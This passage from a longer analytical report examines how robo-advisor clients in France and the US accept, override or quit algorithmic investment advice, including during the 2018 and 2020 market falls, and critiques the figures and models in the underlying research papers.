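Users were much less likely to act on an alert when stock prices were falling. They rebalanced in 22.5% of alert months in October–December 2018 and February–March 2020, compared with 48% at other times. This gives a crash ratio of 0.47 for acting on an alert and about 1.5 (77.5% ÷ 52%) for leaving one unanswered. The paper combines the two downturns and gives no separate figure for March 2020. February 2020 also includes almost three weeks before the crash began.

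After a fall in stock prices, returning to the target usually means buying stocks. Among users who rebalanced, about the same share followed the robot's recommendation in falling markets as at other times. Some frightened savers probably rejected the advice, but if fear had mainly led people to do the opposite of what the robot suggested, that share should have dropped. The number of users who traded at all did change.

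Part of the decline may come from how the study counts alerts. It counts one in every month when drift is past the threshold, but the 2022 version describes emails that stop after two months. If that rule stayed in place and the researchers didn't correct for it, someone whose portfolio crossed the threshold in October 2018 and stayed there would have received no email in December, but the study would count her as ignoring one. This matters less for the shorter fall in 2020. In slides for a June 2024 conference, Bianchi and Brière list the effects of the service in bad times as an open question.

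### What an ignored alert means

A saver who leaves an alert unanswered may have refused the advice, missed the email or put off the decision. Her own trades can trigger an alert, and refusal is most plausible in those cases. Someone who deliberately moved money out of stocks has good reason to ignore an email suggesting that she move it back.

Login records offer some evidence that most clients who ignored an alert did not log in, rather than logging in and rejecting the recommended trades. An alert raised the number of logins by 0.31 a month more for users than for the robo-curious, and it raised the chance of rebalancing by 29.5 percentage points more. If each extra login came from a different person, nearly everyone whom the email brought to the website went on to rebalance. The comparison is only suggestive, because one person can log in several times, and the login records end in November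 2018 while the trading records run to 2021.

Users weren't generally neglecting their accounts. Their monthly logins rose by 0.28 after they subscribed, from an average of about one, or by 0.14 excluding the month of subscription. In the 2022 version, the increase was largest at the start and faded, at least temporarily, after about three months.

The login records stop too early to show whether savers stayed away from the website in March 2020 or logged in and decided not to buy. The 2024 slides cite research by Olafsson and Pagel (2021) in which investors checked their portfolios less often when markets were falling. If the French savers did the same, many never saw what the robot recommended during the crash. But an unanswered email doesn't show whether a saver was avoiding bad news or had forgotten about the account.

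The 44% response rate also doesn't show how many savers ignored every alert. All savers could be responding to a little less than half of their alerts, or 44% of them could be responding to every alert and the rest to none. In the second case, more than half of savers would be paying for alerts that had no effect on their portfolios.

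## French robo-advisor clients: risk levels at sign-up and withdrawals in March 2020

Amundi's savers had to approve each rebalancing trade, but most robo-advisors trade without clients' approval. In *Good old lockdown*, Boulu-Reshef and Jones describe a French one whose clients, after joining, could only deposit money, withdraw it or change their risk level. Clients of such a service can also disagree with the algorithm earlier, when they sign up and see the risk level it recommends. Evidence from France suggests that they often disagree at sign-up but rarely act afterwards, even in a crash.

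### Choosing a risk level

In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) studied the risk levels clients chose when they signed up with a leading French robo-advisor, which shared its data on condition of anonymity. The data cover 4,645 contracts that 3,856 people signed over 105 days. All were for assurance-vie, a tax-efficient savings plan set up as a life insurance policy.

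A new client registers, runs a simulation and fills in a questionnaire. An algorithm turns her answers into a risk level from 2 to 10, and the next screen shows that level and the matching portfolio. She can confirm the level or open a "Modify" panel, which lists the other levels and their portfolios side by side. After that she only has to sign the legal documents.

At risk level 2, 70% of the money goes into a fund that protects the client's capital and 15% goes into stocks. The share of stocks rises with each level, reaching 100% at level 10.

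Clients kept the recommended risk level in 55% of contracts and chose a different one in 45%. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recommended level | Stocks in the portfolio | Contracts | Clients kept the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 93 | 88% |
| 3 | 20% | 240 | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 85 | 85% |
| 5 | 40% | 154 | 88% |
| 6 | 50% | 497 | 81% |
| 7 | 60% | 391 | 65% |
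| 8 | 70% | 1,120 | 49% |
| 9 | 80% | 1,869 | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 196 | 82% |

Clients who were recommended cautious risk levels mostly accepted them. Recommendations of levels 7 to 9 account for 73% of the contracts but 91% of the changes. Level 9 was by far the most common recommendation, and almost two out of three clients who received it picked a different level.

Clients raised their risk level in 1,645 contracts and lowered it in 448. The average increase was 1.4 levels and the average decrease was 2.7. This doesn't mean that cautious clients disagreed more strongly, because someone at level 9, for example, can go up only one level but down seven.

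At least 771 of the 1,645 upward moves started at level 9, where the only step up is to level 10. Levels other than 9 produced only 910 changes, and the 36 from level 10 could only go down, so at most 874 upward moves started elsewhere. About 420 more clients went from level 8 straight to level 10. Together, these moves mean that at least a quarter of all new contracts held only stocks because the client had overruled the algorithm.

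Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many of these clients had already decided on an all-stock portfolio, so the recommendation mattered little to them. The high acceptance rate at level 10 fits this explanation, since clients who already wanted only stocks had no reason to change that recommendation. If they are right, accepting a recommendation doesn't show trust in the algorithm, because some clients who accepted may have ignored the advice too and already wanted the same portfolio.

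For a client with €10,000, moving from risk level 9 to level 10 shifts €2,000 from bonds to stocks. If stocks then fell by 30% and bonds stayed flat, she would lose €3,000 instead of €2,400. The move also affects what she can override later. Rebalancing after a crash normally means selling bonds to buy stocks, but an all-stock portfolio has no bonds to sell. Because the algorithm never makes this trade for her, her not objecting to it isn't evidence that she approves of it.

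Very few clients made the largest downward moves. Clients who turned down level 10 chose a level six steps lower on only about a dozen contracts, which meant holding 30% stocks instead of 100%.

### What the 45% leaves out

The 55% acceptance rate covers only people who signed a contract. It leaves out anyone who saw the recommendation, disliked it and closed the page, and the firm kept the number of such people confidential. The rate therefore can't be compared with Amundi's 7.7%, which is the share of savers who subscribed out of all who started the process.

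The rate is also calculated per contract, so someone who signed three contracts and raised the risk on all of them counts three times. Each person signed 1.2 contracts on average.

The paper's click data also conflict with its counts of final choices. At least three-quarters of users have no recorded change in the "Modify" panel. Those users hold at least 2,892 contracts, which leaves at most 1,753 for everyone else, yet 2,093 contracts ended at a level other than the recommended one. So at least 340 of the changed contracts belong to users with no recorded change. Perhaps the click records are incomplete, or some clients changed their level another way. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The counts of final choices agree with one another throughout the paper, so they seem more reliable than the click counts.

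### Whether an explanation helped

The study tested whether people accept a recommendation more often when they can see the reasons for it. The firm randomly assigned each user to one of two versions of the recommendation screen. The client saw a chart explaining the risk level in 2,291 contracts, and only the level and portfolio in 2,354. Anyone who started over got the same version again.

The chart described the typical person at the client's recommended level, with bars for things like how long they planned to invest, how likely they were to need the money early, their attitude to risk and their finances. A client at level 9 could therefore see what level 9 clients are usually like, but not which of her own answers had put her there.

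The acceptance rate was 55.3% with the chart and 54.6% without it. The margin of error on that difference is about three percentage points, so the chart may have had a small effect but almost certainly not a large one. The chart didn't affect whether people moved up or down, or how many times they went through the process.

In one apparent exception, among people on computers who had chosen a lower level than recommended, those who saw the chart went down about 0.4 of a level further than those who didn't. The difference stopped being statistically significant once Boulu-Reshef and colleagues accounted for whether people had used the site before, and they don't treat it as a reliable finding. Their caution is sensible because the result comes from a small part of the sample and they hadn't publicly registered their analysis in advance, which they attribute to confidentiality rules and the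 firm's schedule. The firm helped design the chart but had no control over the analysis or publication.

The trial is good evidence against this chart but weaker evidence against explanations in general. According to *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, European law requires firms to explain why a life insurance plan suits the client's own characteristics, and a chart about the typical client only partly does that. A line such as "you said you might need half of this money within two years" might have a different effect.

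A good explanation wouldn't necessarily raise the acceptance rate. If the algorithm has misjudged a client, a good explanation would help her notice and reject the advice. The overall rate could then stay the same even if more clients accepted good advice and refused bad advice. The trial didn't measure which clients got good advice, so it can't show whether this happened.

Device and prior use of the site did predict acceptance. The odds of acceptance were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning users. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting on a computer would have about a 58% chance on a phone.

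Boulu-Reshef and colleagues stress that the device may not have caused either difference, since clients chose whether to use a phone or a computer. Clients who have already researched their options may prefer a computer. Still, phone users also opened the "Modify" panel less often, and comparing nine portfolios side by side is harder on a small screen. If the device itself matters, a firm could raise its acceptance rate just by moving customers to an app.

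First-time users opened the panel and tried other levels more often than returning users did, but were more likely to end up with the recommended level. Many may have tried other levels and then gone back to the recommended one. Someone who does that has considered the advice more carefully than someone who confirms it right away, though both count as accepting it.

### Recommended and chosen levels in earlier years

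An earlier working paper, *Algorithmic vs. Human Portfolio Choice* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and von Wilczur, 2022), studied the same choice at Yomoni, a French robo-advisor. It found that the recommended risk levels broadly agreed with portfolio theory, according to the Institut Louis Bachelier's *Review of the workshop “Financial advice, Profiling and Portfolio Choice of Households”*. The algorithm used many kinds of information, but its recommendations depended heavily on what clients said about taking financial risk.

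This makes a change of level harder to interpret. If the recommendation mostly repeats what a client said about risk, a client who rejects it is partly contradicting herself. She might have found the questions hard to answer in the abstract and only understood her preference when she saw actual portfolios.

Boulu-Reshef and Jones report the average recommended and chosen risk levels for three groups of clients who joined a French robo-advisor between August 2015 and June 2020. The 6,857 who joined before July 2018 were recommended a level of 7.08 on average and chose 6.99. The 3,043 who joined over the next year chose 6.73 on average after a recommendation of 6.79. For the 5,291 who joined after them, the two averages were 7.04 and 7.03.

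Averages this close can hide many changes that cancel out. The chosen levels were more spread out than the recommended ones in all three groups, so some clients must have moved toward the extremes. Overall, though, clients in the three groups didn't take more risk than recommended, while those in the 2026 trial chose about a quarter of a level more on average. Boulu-Reshef and Jones say that most clients accepted the suggestion. The gap between the two studies could come from differences in the firms, products, clients or stock market conditions, but the effect of market conditions is hard to check because the trial's dates are confidential.

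### Withdrawals in March 2020

*Good old lockdown* is mainly about what these clients did with their money during the pandemic. Boulu-Reshef and Jones had a record of every transaction up to October 2021 and excluded those the firm made itself, such as rebalancing trades and fees. They don't name the firm. Yomoni helped finance the research programme behind the paper (Institut Louis Bachelier, *PREF*, 2024), and Jones was an associate researcher at Yomoni from 2021 to 2024 (Jones, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2024).

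They date the crash from February 20 to April 7, 2020. France's first lockdown ran from March 17 to May 10. The table gives their monthly totals and the net inflow calculated from those totals.

| Month | Withdrawals | Amount withdrawn | Unscheduled deposits | Net inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 50 | €1.3 million | 1,799 | €5.9 million |
| January 2020 | 62 | €0.4 million | 2,388 | €9.6 million |
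| February 2020 | 74 | €0.9 million | 2,529 | €9.9 million |
| March 2020 | 141 | €2.5 million | 3,785 | €8.6 million |
| April 2020 | 66 | €0.7 million | 2,963 | €7.5 million |
| May 2020 | 55 | €0.3 million | 2,734 | €6.5 million |

March 2020 had 141 withdrawals, the most of any month from January 2018 to October 2021. The crash ratio is about 2.3 when measured against the December to February average of 62 a month, but only 1.4 against the 2019 average of 98. May 2019, when there was no crash, had 129 withdrawals.

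The number of clients was also growing quickly, so withdrawals would have risen somewhat anyway. About 9,900 people had joined by the end of June 2019 and 15,191 a year later. Assuming that people joined at a steady pace within each twelve months, there were about 0.96 withdrawals a month for every 100 clients in 2019, 0.49 from December to February, and 1.03 in March 2020. The March rate was then about 2.1 times the rate in the previous three months and 1.1 times the 2019 rate. These figures are rough because the client counts include people who had since left.

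The crash doubled withdrawals if March 2020 is compared with the preceding winter, but barely changed them if it is compared with 2019. The winter is probably the better baseline, because withdrawals dropped in December 2019 and stayed low after the crash, ranging from 55 to 101 a month between April 2020 and October 2021 even though the firm kept gaining clients. Boulu-Reshef and Jones don't explain the drop, but if it came from a change in the firm's rules or clientele, 2019 would be a poor baseline for March.

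Even with the higher ratio, only about 1% of clients withdrew money, if each of the 141 withdrawals came from a different client.

Withdrawals rose more by amount than by number. Clients withdrew €2.5 million in March, about three times the monthly average for either comparison period. The average withdrawal was €17,800, compared with about €8,400 in 2019. Clients with larger accounts may have been more likely to leave, or clients may have withdrawn a larger share of their accounts. With so few withdrawals, a handful of wealthy clients can also change the total a lot. In December 2019, 50 withdrawals came to €1.3 million.

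Boulu-Reshef and Jones count closing an account as a withdrawal, so readers can't calculate a quit rate from their figures. They also leave withdrawals out of their statistical analysis because there were so few. Nobody has therefore checked whether the clients who withdrew were new or long-standing, or whether they held more stocks than others.

Withdrawals fell by more than half in April, which suggests that clients who withdrew money in March were reacting to falling prices. If they had mainly needed cash because the lockdown had cut their income, withdrawals should have stayed high in April and May as the lockdown went on. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the need for cash may have eased quickly. France spent heavily on protecting jobs and incomes, and people under lockdown had fewer ways to spend money.

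Withdrawals showed no clear jump during an earlier fall in the market. US stocks, which made up most of the firm's portfolios, dropped by 19.5% between September and late December 2018. Clients made 89 withdrawals in November, 73 in December and 119 in January. But the amount withdrawn in December 2018 was 37% of the amount deposited, compared with 23% in March 2020. Boulu-Reshef and Jones write that the share never exceeded 26%, but their own monthly figures contradict this.

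### Clients who added money

Far more clients put money in during the crash than took it out. The number of unscheduled deposits, which clients make on their own initiative, rose by 50% between February and March. Their total value rose by only 2%, because the average deposit fell from about €3,900 to €2,700. Clients put in €11.1 million in March, including automatic monthly deposits, and took out €2.5 million, for a net inflow of €8.6 million.

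That inflow doesn't prove that existing clients were calm, because it includes deposits from people opening new accounts. A rush of new clients looking for cheap stocks could hide considerable fear among existing ones.

Boulu-Reshef and Jones avoid this problem by following fixed groups of people who joined before the crash. They use logistic regression, which measures how the odds of an event change with circumstances, to estimate the chance that a client makes an unscheduled deposit on a given day. They account for income, wealth, age, financial knowledge, and the level and volatility of the US stock market.

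During the crash, the odds of a deposit rose by 48% for people who had joined before July 2018 and by 53% for those who joined in the following year. These percentages are based on reading the paper's estimates as changes in the logarithm of the odds, the only reading that makes sense. The paper labels them as changes in probability, but one of them is 2.0, and a probability can't rise by 200 percentage points.

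The lockdown also raised the odds, by 25% to 30%, but its effect didn't simply add to that of the crash. In the three weeks when the two overlapped, the odds were about 38% above normal for the older group and 47% for the newer one. Boulu-Reshef and Jones say that investors "were not doubly panicked", but "panicked" is the wrong word because these investors were adding money.

They interpret the extra deposits during the crash as evidence of market timing, that is, of clients trying to buy while prices were low. This seems likely for some of them. A deposit isn't an override, since the algorithm invests it according to the client's existing risk level, but it does show that the client was paying attention to the account. These clients could have lowered their risk when they logged in to add money, and they didn't.

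The evidence on automatic monthly deposits is less clear. Boulu-Reshef and Jones conclude that clients reduced them in response to the crisis and so lowered their long-term savings plans. In the older group, the crash and the lockdown each had a negative effect separately, but their overlap had a large positive effect, so the net result for late March is hard to work out. Across the whole firm, the number of these deposits rose every month from February to May, though new clients account for at least some of the increase.

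### Changes of risk level during the crash

A client who lost confidence in her portfolio could lower her risk level instead of withdrawing money, and a record of withdrawals doesn't include that kind of override.

Boulu-Reshef and Jones leave these changes to *Managing a Lazy Investment*, a companion paper by Benoit, Dudek and Jones that uses the same data. It was still under review in March 2024, according to Jones. *Robo-advisors seek to reassure investors in the face of Covid-19*, an article on the trade site Anyti.me from the first months of the pandemic, reports a figure from Yomoni for the crash itself. Yomoni said that almost 98% of the 16,000 portfolios it then managed had stayed at the risk level set when the client first invested. The changes came from clients who already had the most cautious portfolios and wanted even fewer stocks.

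Slightly more than 2% of 16,000 portfolios is a little over 320. The 2% isn't a proper override rate, because it has no stated period. Taken literally, it covers every change since each client joined, including any from 2018 or 2019, so even fewer people would have changed their level because of the crash. A crash ratio can't be calculated, because there is no figure for a normal month. Yomoni also had an interest in telling the press that its customers were staying put.

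If the figure is roughly right, only about 2% of Yomoni's portfolios had moved from their original level by the spring of 2020, whereas clients changed the recommended level at sign-up in 45% of the trial's contracts. The firms may differ, but a gap this large probably reflects the situation more than the people. At sign-up, the client has to make a decision before she can continue, the alternatives are one click away, and she hasn't lost any money yet. Later, her level stays the same unless she decides to look for the setting and change it.

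Frequent overrides at sign-up could also help explain why there were so few in March 2020, since a client who has chosen her own risk level has less reason to change it later. This could be tested by checking whether clients who had accepted the recommended level were more likely to change it during the crash than those who had picked their own.

The sign-up questionnaire in Boulu-Reshef and Jones's study asked clients whether handing a portfolio to a management company means no longer making investment decisions oneself. Only 71% to 74% gave the answer the firm counted as correct, so more than a quarter joined with a mistaken or uncertain idea of who would make the decisions.

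Yomoni's figure also leaves out people who wanted to change their risk level but didn't go through with it. The company said it was getting a huge number of calls from worried clients who wanted a more cautious portfolio, and that it was advising people to think long term and not try to outsmart the markets. Some callers presumably found this persuasive and were glad of it later. Others may have felt the firm had talked them out of a decision that was theirs to make. Yomoni didn't say how many people called, so we can't know how many of the 98% had tried to change their level.

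## Vanguard's hybrid service: who quits, and when

Yomoni urged clients who called during the 2020 crash to think long term. Records from Vanguard's hybrid robo-advisor give some idea of how much difference a human adviser makes, though they cover calmer years. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers almost at random, so researchers could compare similar clients with different advisers. The records also include a proper quit rate, which the French data don't.

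### What clients agree to

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes how Vanguard Personal Advisor Services worked between 2015 and 2017. After the usual questionnaire, an algorithm put a new client on one of five glide paths, each a target allocation that changes over time. A human adviser then explained the plan, and the client joined only if she accepted it. From then on, the algorithm checked her portfolio every quarter and rebalanced it if it had drifted far enough from the target. The service charged at most 0.30% a year on top of the funds' own fees.

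Rossi and Utkus (2020) add in an earlier version of the study, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, that the adviser could adjust the plan within "standardized guardrails" before the client enrolled. So clients could override the algorithm at sign-up, as many French clients did, but neither version reports how often this happened. After enrolling, clients could still ask their adviser to change the portfolio. Rossi and Utkus couldn't observe those requests and write only that they are anecdotally rare. Quitting is the only override with a measured rate at this service, and the full override rate must be at least somewhat higher.

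The quit rates come from *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), which describes its source only as a large US hybrid robo-advisor. The source is almost certainly Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), an earlier version by the same five people, names that service and has many of the same exact figures, including an average balance of $758,378. According to the 2023 version, the data run from January 2014 to March 2018. Greig works at Vanguard, and coauthor Utkus worked there until 2020.

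These clients were atypical savers. Their average age was 64, they had been with Vanguard for almost 14 years, and half had more than about $479,000 in the service. They had also managed their own investments before joining, so quitting usually meant going back to something familiar. Someone who has never bought a fund on her own might find it harder to leave.

### Comparing one adviser with another

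Clients with more than $500,000 got their own adviser, while those with less shared a pool of advisers, according to *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023), a set of slides on the same research. A scheduling system matched each new client with an adviser based on when she was free for a first call and which advisers had time. Managers wanted to spread the work evenly and didn't consider how good an adviser was at keeping clients.

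Greig and colleagues classify advisers by how many of their clients stayed. A client's own decision to leave would lower her adviser's score, so simply comparing scores with departures would produce a link even if advisers made no difference. They avoid this with a leave-one-out measure, which calculates the score separately for each client:

adviser's retention rate = other clients who stayed ÷ all other clients assigned to that adviser

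Suppose an adviser has 100 clients and ten quit. For a client who stayed, 89 of the other 99 stayed, so the adviser's retention rate is 89.9%. For a client who quit, 90 of the other 99 stayed, so the rate is 90.9%. Because the rate is slightly higher for the client who quit, any remaining distortion works against finding an effect. The researchers also exclude the period in which the client quit, in case something else drove several clients away at once. They classify advisers above the median as high-retention and the rest as low-retention.

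The assignment wasn't perfectly random. The two groups of clients differed by more than chance would normally explain on five of the 17 characteristics the study compares, when chance alone would produce about one such difference. Clients of low-retention advisers were a year older, for example, and 62% of them were men, compared with 58% in the other group. Perhaps retired people were free at different hours and so met different advisers. The differences are small, though, and the results barely change when Greig and colleagues account for them.

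Timing could also distort the score. An adviser who started in 2017 may have a high retention rate simply because her clients have had little time to leave. Greig and colleagues don't adjust the score for this, but the result holds when they control for the calendar week.

A harder problem is that clients met the adviser before enrolling. A persuasive adviser might sign up reluctant people who soon leave, so her clients could quit more often even if she served them as well as other advisers would. Greig and colleagues reply that both types of adviser took on new clients at about the same rate once workload is held constant. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two types could still have enrolled different kinds of people.

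### How many clients left

After one year, 96.2% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 95.5% of those with low-retention advisers. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%. So out of 1,000 clients in each group, about 94 with high-retention advisers and 132 with low-retention advisers would have quit by then.

Many clients joined less than three years before the data end, so Greig and colleagues couldn't just count who was left. They estimate the share who stay, S, by multiplying together the shares who stay in each month:

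S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

Here n is the number of clients still enrolled and under observation at that point, and d is the number who quit. A client who joined six months before the data end counts in the first six terms, then leaves the calculation without counting as a quitter.

At any given time, clients of high-retention advisers were about 25% less likely to quit than other clients. In both groups, quitting peaked about a year after clients joined, then declined. The study doesn't explain the peak, but Vanguard required regular check-in meetings, and an annual review is a natural time to ask whether the fee is worth paying.

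The three-year figures work out to an average quit rate of about 3.2% a year with high-retention advisers and 4.6% with low-retention ones. The study's monthly estimates are 0.346% and 0.473%, or 4.1% and 5.5% a year using the earlier formula. Greig and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of numbers. In either case, about 95 of every 100 clients stayed through a typical year.

Everyone in the study had access to a human adviser, so the results don't show whether a fully automated service would have a higher or lower quit rate. The 25% difference is the effect of getting one kind of adviser instead of another. Rossi and Utkus wrote in 2020 that human involvement "decreases attrition", but in the 2024 version they write only that it may play a role.

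### Quitting after losses

Clients who had lost money were more likely to leave. Greig and colleagues group client-months by whether the client's average return since joining was negative, and calculate the chance of quitting in the following month. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Adviser | Monthly quit rate, average return not negative | Monthly quit rate, average return negative | Relative increase | Extra quitters per 10,000 clients |
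|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-retention | 0.33% | 0.43% | 30% | 10 |
| Low-retention | 0.44% | 0.62% | 41% | 18 |

The 41% increase starts from a usual monthly quit rate of 0.44%, so even among clients who had lost money and had a low-retention adviser, only 0.62% quit in a month. If that rate lasted a whole year, 7.2% would leave, compared with 5.2% at the usual rate. The usual rate would have to rise about 23-fold for one client in ten to leave in a single month.

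Results are similar when the study uses only the client's return in the previous month. With low-retention advisers, the quit rate rose from 0.45% to 0.58% after a negative month. With high-retention advisers, it stayed at about 0.35%. This is the stronger evidence that some advisers make clients less sensitive to losses, because the difference between the two types of adviser is only borderline statistically significant when the study uses the average return since joining.

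Both measures count a client who is down 0.1% the same as one who is down 10%. Clients with a negative average since joining were also mostly recent ones, because stocks rose for most of the period and people enrolled for years were usually ahead. Some of the extra quitting in the table may therefore come from being new to the service.

US stocks fell a few times between 2014 and early 2018, when the data end, but never by close to the third of their value they lost in February and March 2020. The increases of 30% and 41% therefore don't measure how investors react to a crash, which could produce much larger ones. The next section covers what US retirement savers did during the 2020 crash.

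### New clients and long-standing ones

The paper is inconsistent about which clients benefit most from having a high-retention adviser when returns are bad. Greig and colleagues write in the introduction that the effect is stronger for clients who joined recently, but when discussing the regression results they write that it is stronger for long-standing clients. The monthly quit rates below are calculated from their regression table, which splits clients at the median time in the service.

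| Time in the service | Adviser | After a month without a loss | After a month with a loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Low-retention | 0.419% | 0.576% | +0.157 |
| Shorter | High-retention | 0.333% | 0.370% | +0.037 |
| Longer | Low-retention | 0.466% | 0.605% | +0.139 |
| Longer | High-retention | 0.359% | 0.306% | −0.053 |

A high-retention adviser reduced the reaction to a loss by 0.120 percentage points among newer clients (0.157 − 0.037) and by 0.192 points among longer-standing clients. The table therefore supports the later discussion, and the introduction is wrong.

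The mistake probably comes from an earlier draft. In Rossi's 2023 slides, the reduction was 0.158 points for newer clients and 0.102 for longer-standing ones, which fits the claim still in the introduction. The 2023 analysis included about 54,000 more client-months and used the return on the whole stock market, while the newer one uses each client's own return.

Neither ranking is strong evidence. The gap between 0.120 and 0.192 is smaller than its margin of error, judging by the precision of the two estimates, and a change of method reversed it. The new table also undermines a claim in the paper's conclusion that experienced clients react less to turbulence whichever type of adviser they have. With low-retention advisers, experienced and less experienced clients reacted almost equally.

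### Meetings, logins and reasons for leaving

High-retention advisers spent more time with their clients, 133 minutes a year compared with 115. Nearly all of the difference came from meetings the advisers scheduled beyond those Vanguard required. Clients of both types of adviser asked for about the same amount of time.

The pattern reversed in bad markets, when clients of low-retention advisers spent more time with them. Greig and colleagues think that high-retention advisers build clients' confidence before a loss, while the others try to reassure clients afterward, when it is too late for some. This is plausible, but Vanguard assigned only the adviser, not the amount of meeting time. Advisers who meet clients more may also be better organized or easier to talk to, so telling other advisers to book another 18 minutes a year might achieve little.

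Clients with low-retention advisers also spent more time on the website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401, and the gap widened when markets fell. All clients logged in less in falling markets than in rising ones, as in the research on investors' attention that Bianchi and Brière cite. Still, nearly seven hours a year on the website suggests that clients were paying attention. Rossi and Utkus report that clients logged in more often after joining the service but spent about six fewer hours a year managing their investments, so they seem to have kept checking their balance but stopped making decisions about it.

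Vanguard asked clients who quit for their reasons and recorded one for more than 95% of them. This evidence is unusually direct, since research in this field mostly has to infer investors' motives from their clicks. Excluding deaths, 29% wanted to manage their own money, 8% had moved their assets to another company, and 6% disagreed with the service's investment philosophy. The remaining 57% gave one of 40 other reasons, including cost and disappointing returns.

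Across both types of adviser, a little under 5% of clients quit each year. If the shares above apply to everyone who quit, about 1.4% of clients a year left to manage their own money and about 0.3% left because they disagreed with the philosophy. The paper doesn't make clear whether the quit rates include deaths. If they do, both estimates are too high, which matters because the clients' average age was 64. Some of those who wanted to manage their own money may have liked the portfolio and planned to hold the same funds without paying the fee.

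Clients who left low-retention advisers were more likely to say they disagreed with the approach or wanted to manage their own money. They were also 50% more likely to keep their money at Vanguard and manage it there, so they seem to have been unhappy with the service rather than the company. Clients who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. If good advisers prevent many departures over the approach, cost will make up a larger share of the remaining departures even if those advisers don't make clients more sensitive to fees.

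### A model of how clients learn

To explain these patterns, Greig and colleagues build a model in which clients gradually learn how good the service is. A client starts with an estimate of how much more it will earn than she would earn by herself. She revises the estimate as returns come in:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (actual result − old estimate)

The weight depends on how confident she was to begin with. The model measures confidence in years of data, so a client with 12 years' worth changes her mind as slowly as someone who had no opinion at first and has since watched the service for 12 years. After one year of results,

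weight = 1 ÷ (initial confidence in years + 1)

The researchers choose the confidence levels that best reproduce how many clients stayed over their first 15 months. The best fit is confidence equivalent to about 20 years of evidence for clients of high-retention advisers and 12 years for the others. If the service does 20 percentage points worse than expected in one year, the more confident client gives that result a weight of 1/21 and lowers her estimate by about 0.95 points, while the less confident client gives it 1/13 and lowers hers by about 1.5 points.

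Every client in the model starts out expecting the service to beat her own investing by about 2.5 percentage points a year. After that terrible year, both clients would still expect it to beat their own investing, by 1.6 and 1.0 points.

A client also gets a benefit from being enrolled that doesn't depend on returns, such as tax advice or peace of mind. She is more likely to quit when the total value of staying is low, but the model adds some randomness, because people also leave for reasons it doesn't include. In a simplified version from the paper's appendix,

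monthly chance of quitting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(V/0.201))

where V is her expected monthly benefit, both financial and personal, multiplied by an average of 180 months left to invest. Putting in the study's estimates gives starting rates of 0.35% with a high-retention adviser and 0.44% with a low-retention one, close to the real figures. After the year that fell 20 points short, the formula gives about 0.7% and 1.4%. So the model implies that quitting would double or triple after such a year, and that at least 98% of clients would still stay in any given month.

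This is only a rough extrapolation. Returns in the data varied so little that a 20-point shortfall is more than four standard deviations from the average, which makes it practically impossible under the model. The model also assumes that clients calmly update an estimate, but in a real crash they might panic and behave differently.

Comparing new clients with long-standing ones doesn't test the model very well, either. People who learn should react less to each new month as they gain experience. But someone who starts with confidence equivalent to 12 years of experience would be only about 15% less sensitive after two more years, and the data are too noisy to detect a change that small.

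The size of the personal benefit is hard to believe. The model can explain why so few clients quit only if being enrolled is worth 4.8% of a client's money every year with a low-retention adviser and 5.1% with a high-retention one, on top of any investment gains. By the paper's conversion, joining with a low-retention adviser is equivalent to an 83% increase in wealth. Greig and colleagues suggest this benefit may reflect tax and estate planning, or clients acting as if they expected better returns than the service had delivered.

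Inertia seems at least as likely an explanation. In the model, every client reconsiders the service every month, and quitting takes no effort. A real client who never thinks about leaving, or keeps putting off the phone call, would therefore appear to benefit enormously from staying.

### Informing clients or persuading them to stay

Greig and colleagues interpret a good adviser's work in two ways. She may give clients accurate information, so they understand why a bad month reveals little about a long-term plan, or she may coach, comfort and persuade them. Both would make clients more confident and less likely to quit, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two with their model.

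Some of the evidence suggests that information helps explain why clients stay. Clients of high-retention advisers spent less time searching the website and, when they left, were less likely to cite disagreement with the method. A well-informed investor would also usually ignore a single bad month.

However, confidence explains little of the advisers' value in the model. Moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth. Greater confidence alone would be worth 0.4%, and the larger personal benefit alone 8.9%. Greig and colleagues suggest that good advisers reduce distrust of automation or give clients a "warm glow" from feeling looked after, neither of which requires the client to know more about her portfolio.

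In the 2023 version of their paper, Greig and colleagues treated quitting as a sign of algorithm aversion and described using the service as a continuing psychological burden on clients. By the 2025 version, they estimated that clients get a continuing benefit from it. Quitting behavior was nearly the same in both versions, so it is probably a weak guide to what clients feel.

It is also uncertain how much clients gain by staying. The model's 2.5-point advantage comes from comparing clients' returns with those of people who managed their own money, some of whom held only cash while stocks were rising. Rossi and Utkus compare portfolios before and after people joined and find that expected returns fell slightly. Clients benefited from lower risk, as total volatility fell by about 16%. This before-and-after comparison is the better one, and it doesn't support promising clients higher returns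 to persuade them to stay.

Researchers could test whether high-retention advisers mainly inform clients or mainly persuade them by looking at which clients stay. Advisers who mainly inform should keep the clients who benefit from the service and lose the others, while advisers who mainly persuade should keep both groups. Someone who already held cheap, diversified index funds, for example, may now be paying 0.30% a year for little change. Rossi and Utkus find that the people who benefit most are the least likely to quit, but they don't report whether this pattern is stronger among clients of high-retention advisers.

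In the model, the fees from a client with a high-retention adviser are worth about 8% more to Vanguard because the client stays longer. This gives Vanguard good reason to reward advisers for retention, whether or not their clients understand what they are paying for. Persuading clients to stay without that understanding could weaken their control, even if they keep all their options.

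## US retirement accounts in the first quarter of 2020

Records from 401(k) plans, the workplace retirement accounts common in the United States, cover the crash of early 2020, while Vanguard's hybrid records end in 2018. The 401(k) records also include savers whose employers had placed them with a robo-advisor by default, a group missing from the Indian, French and Vanguard data.

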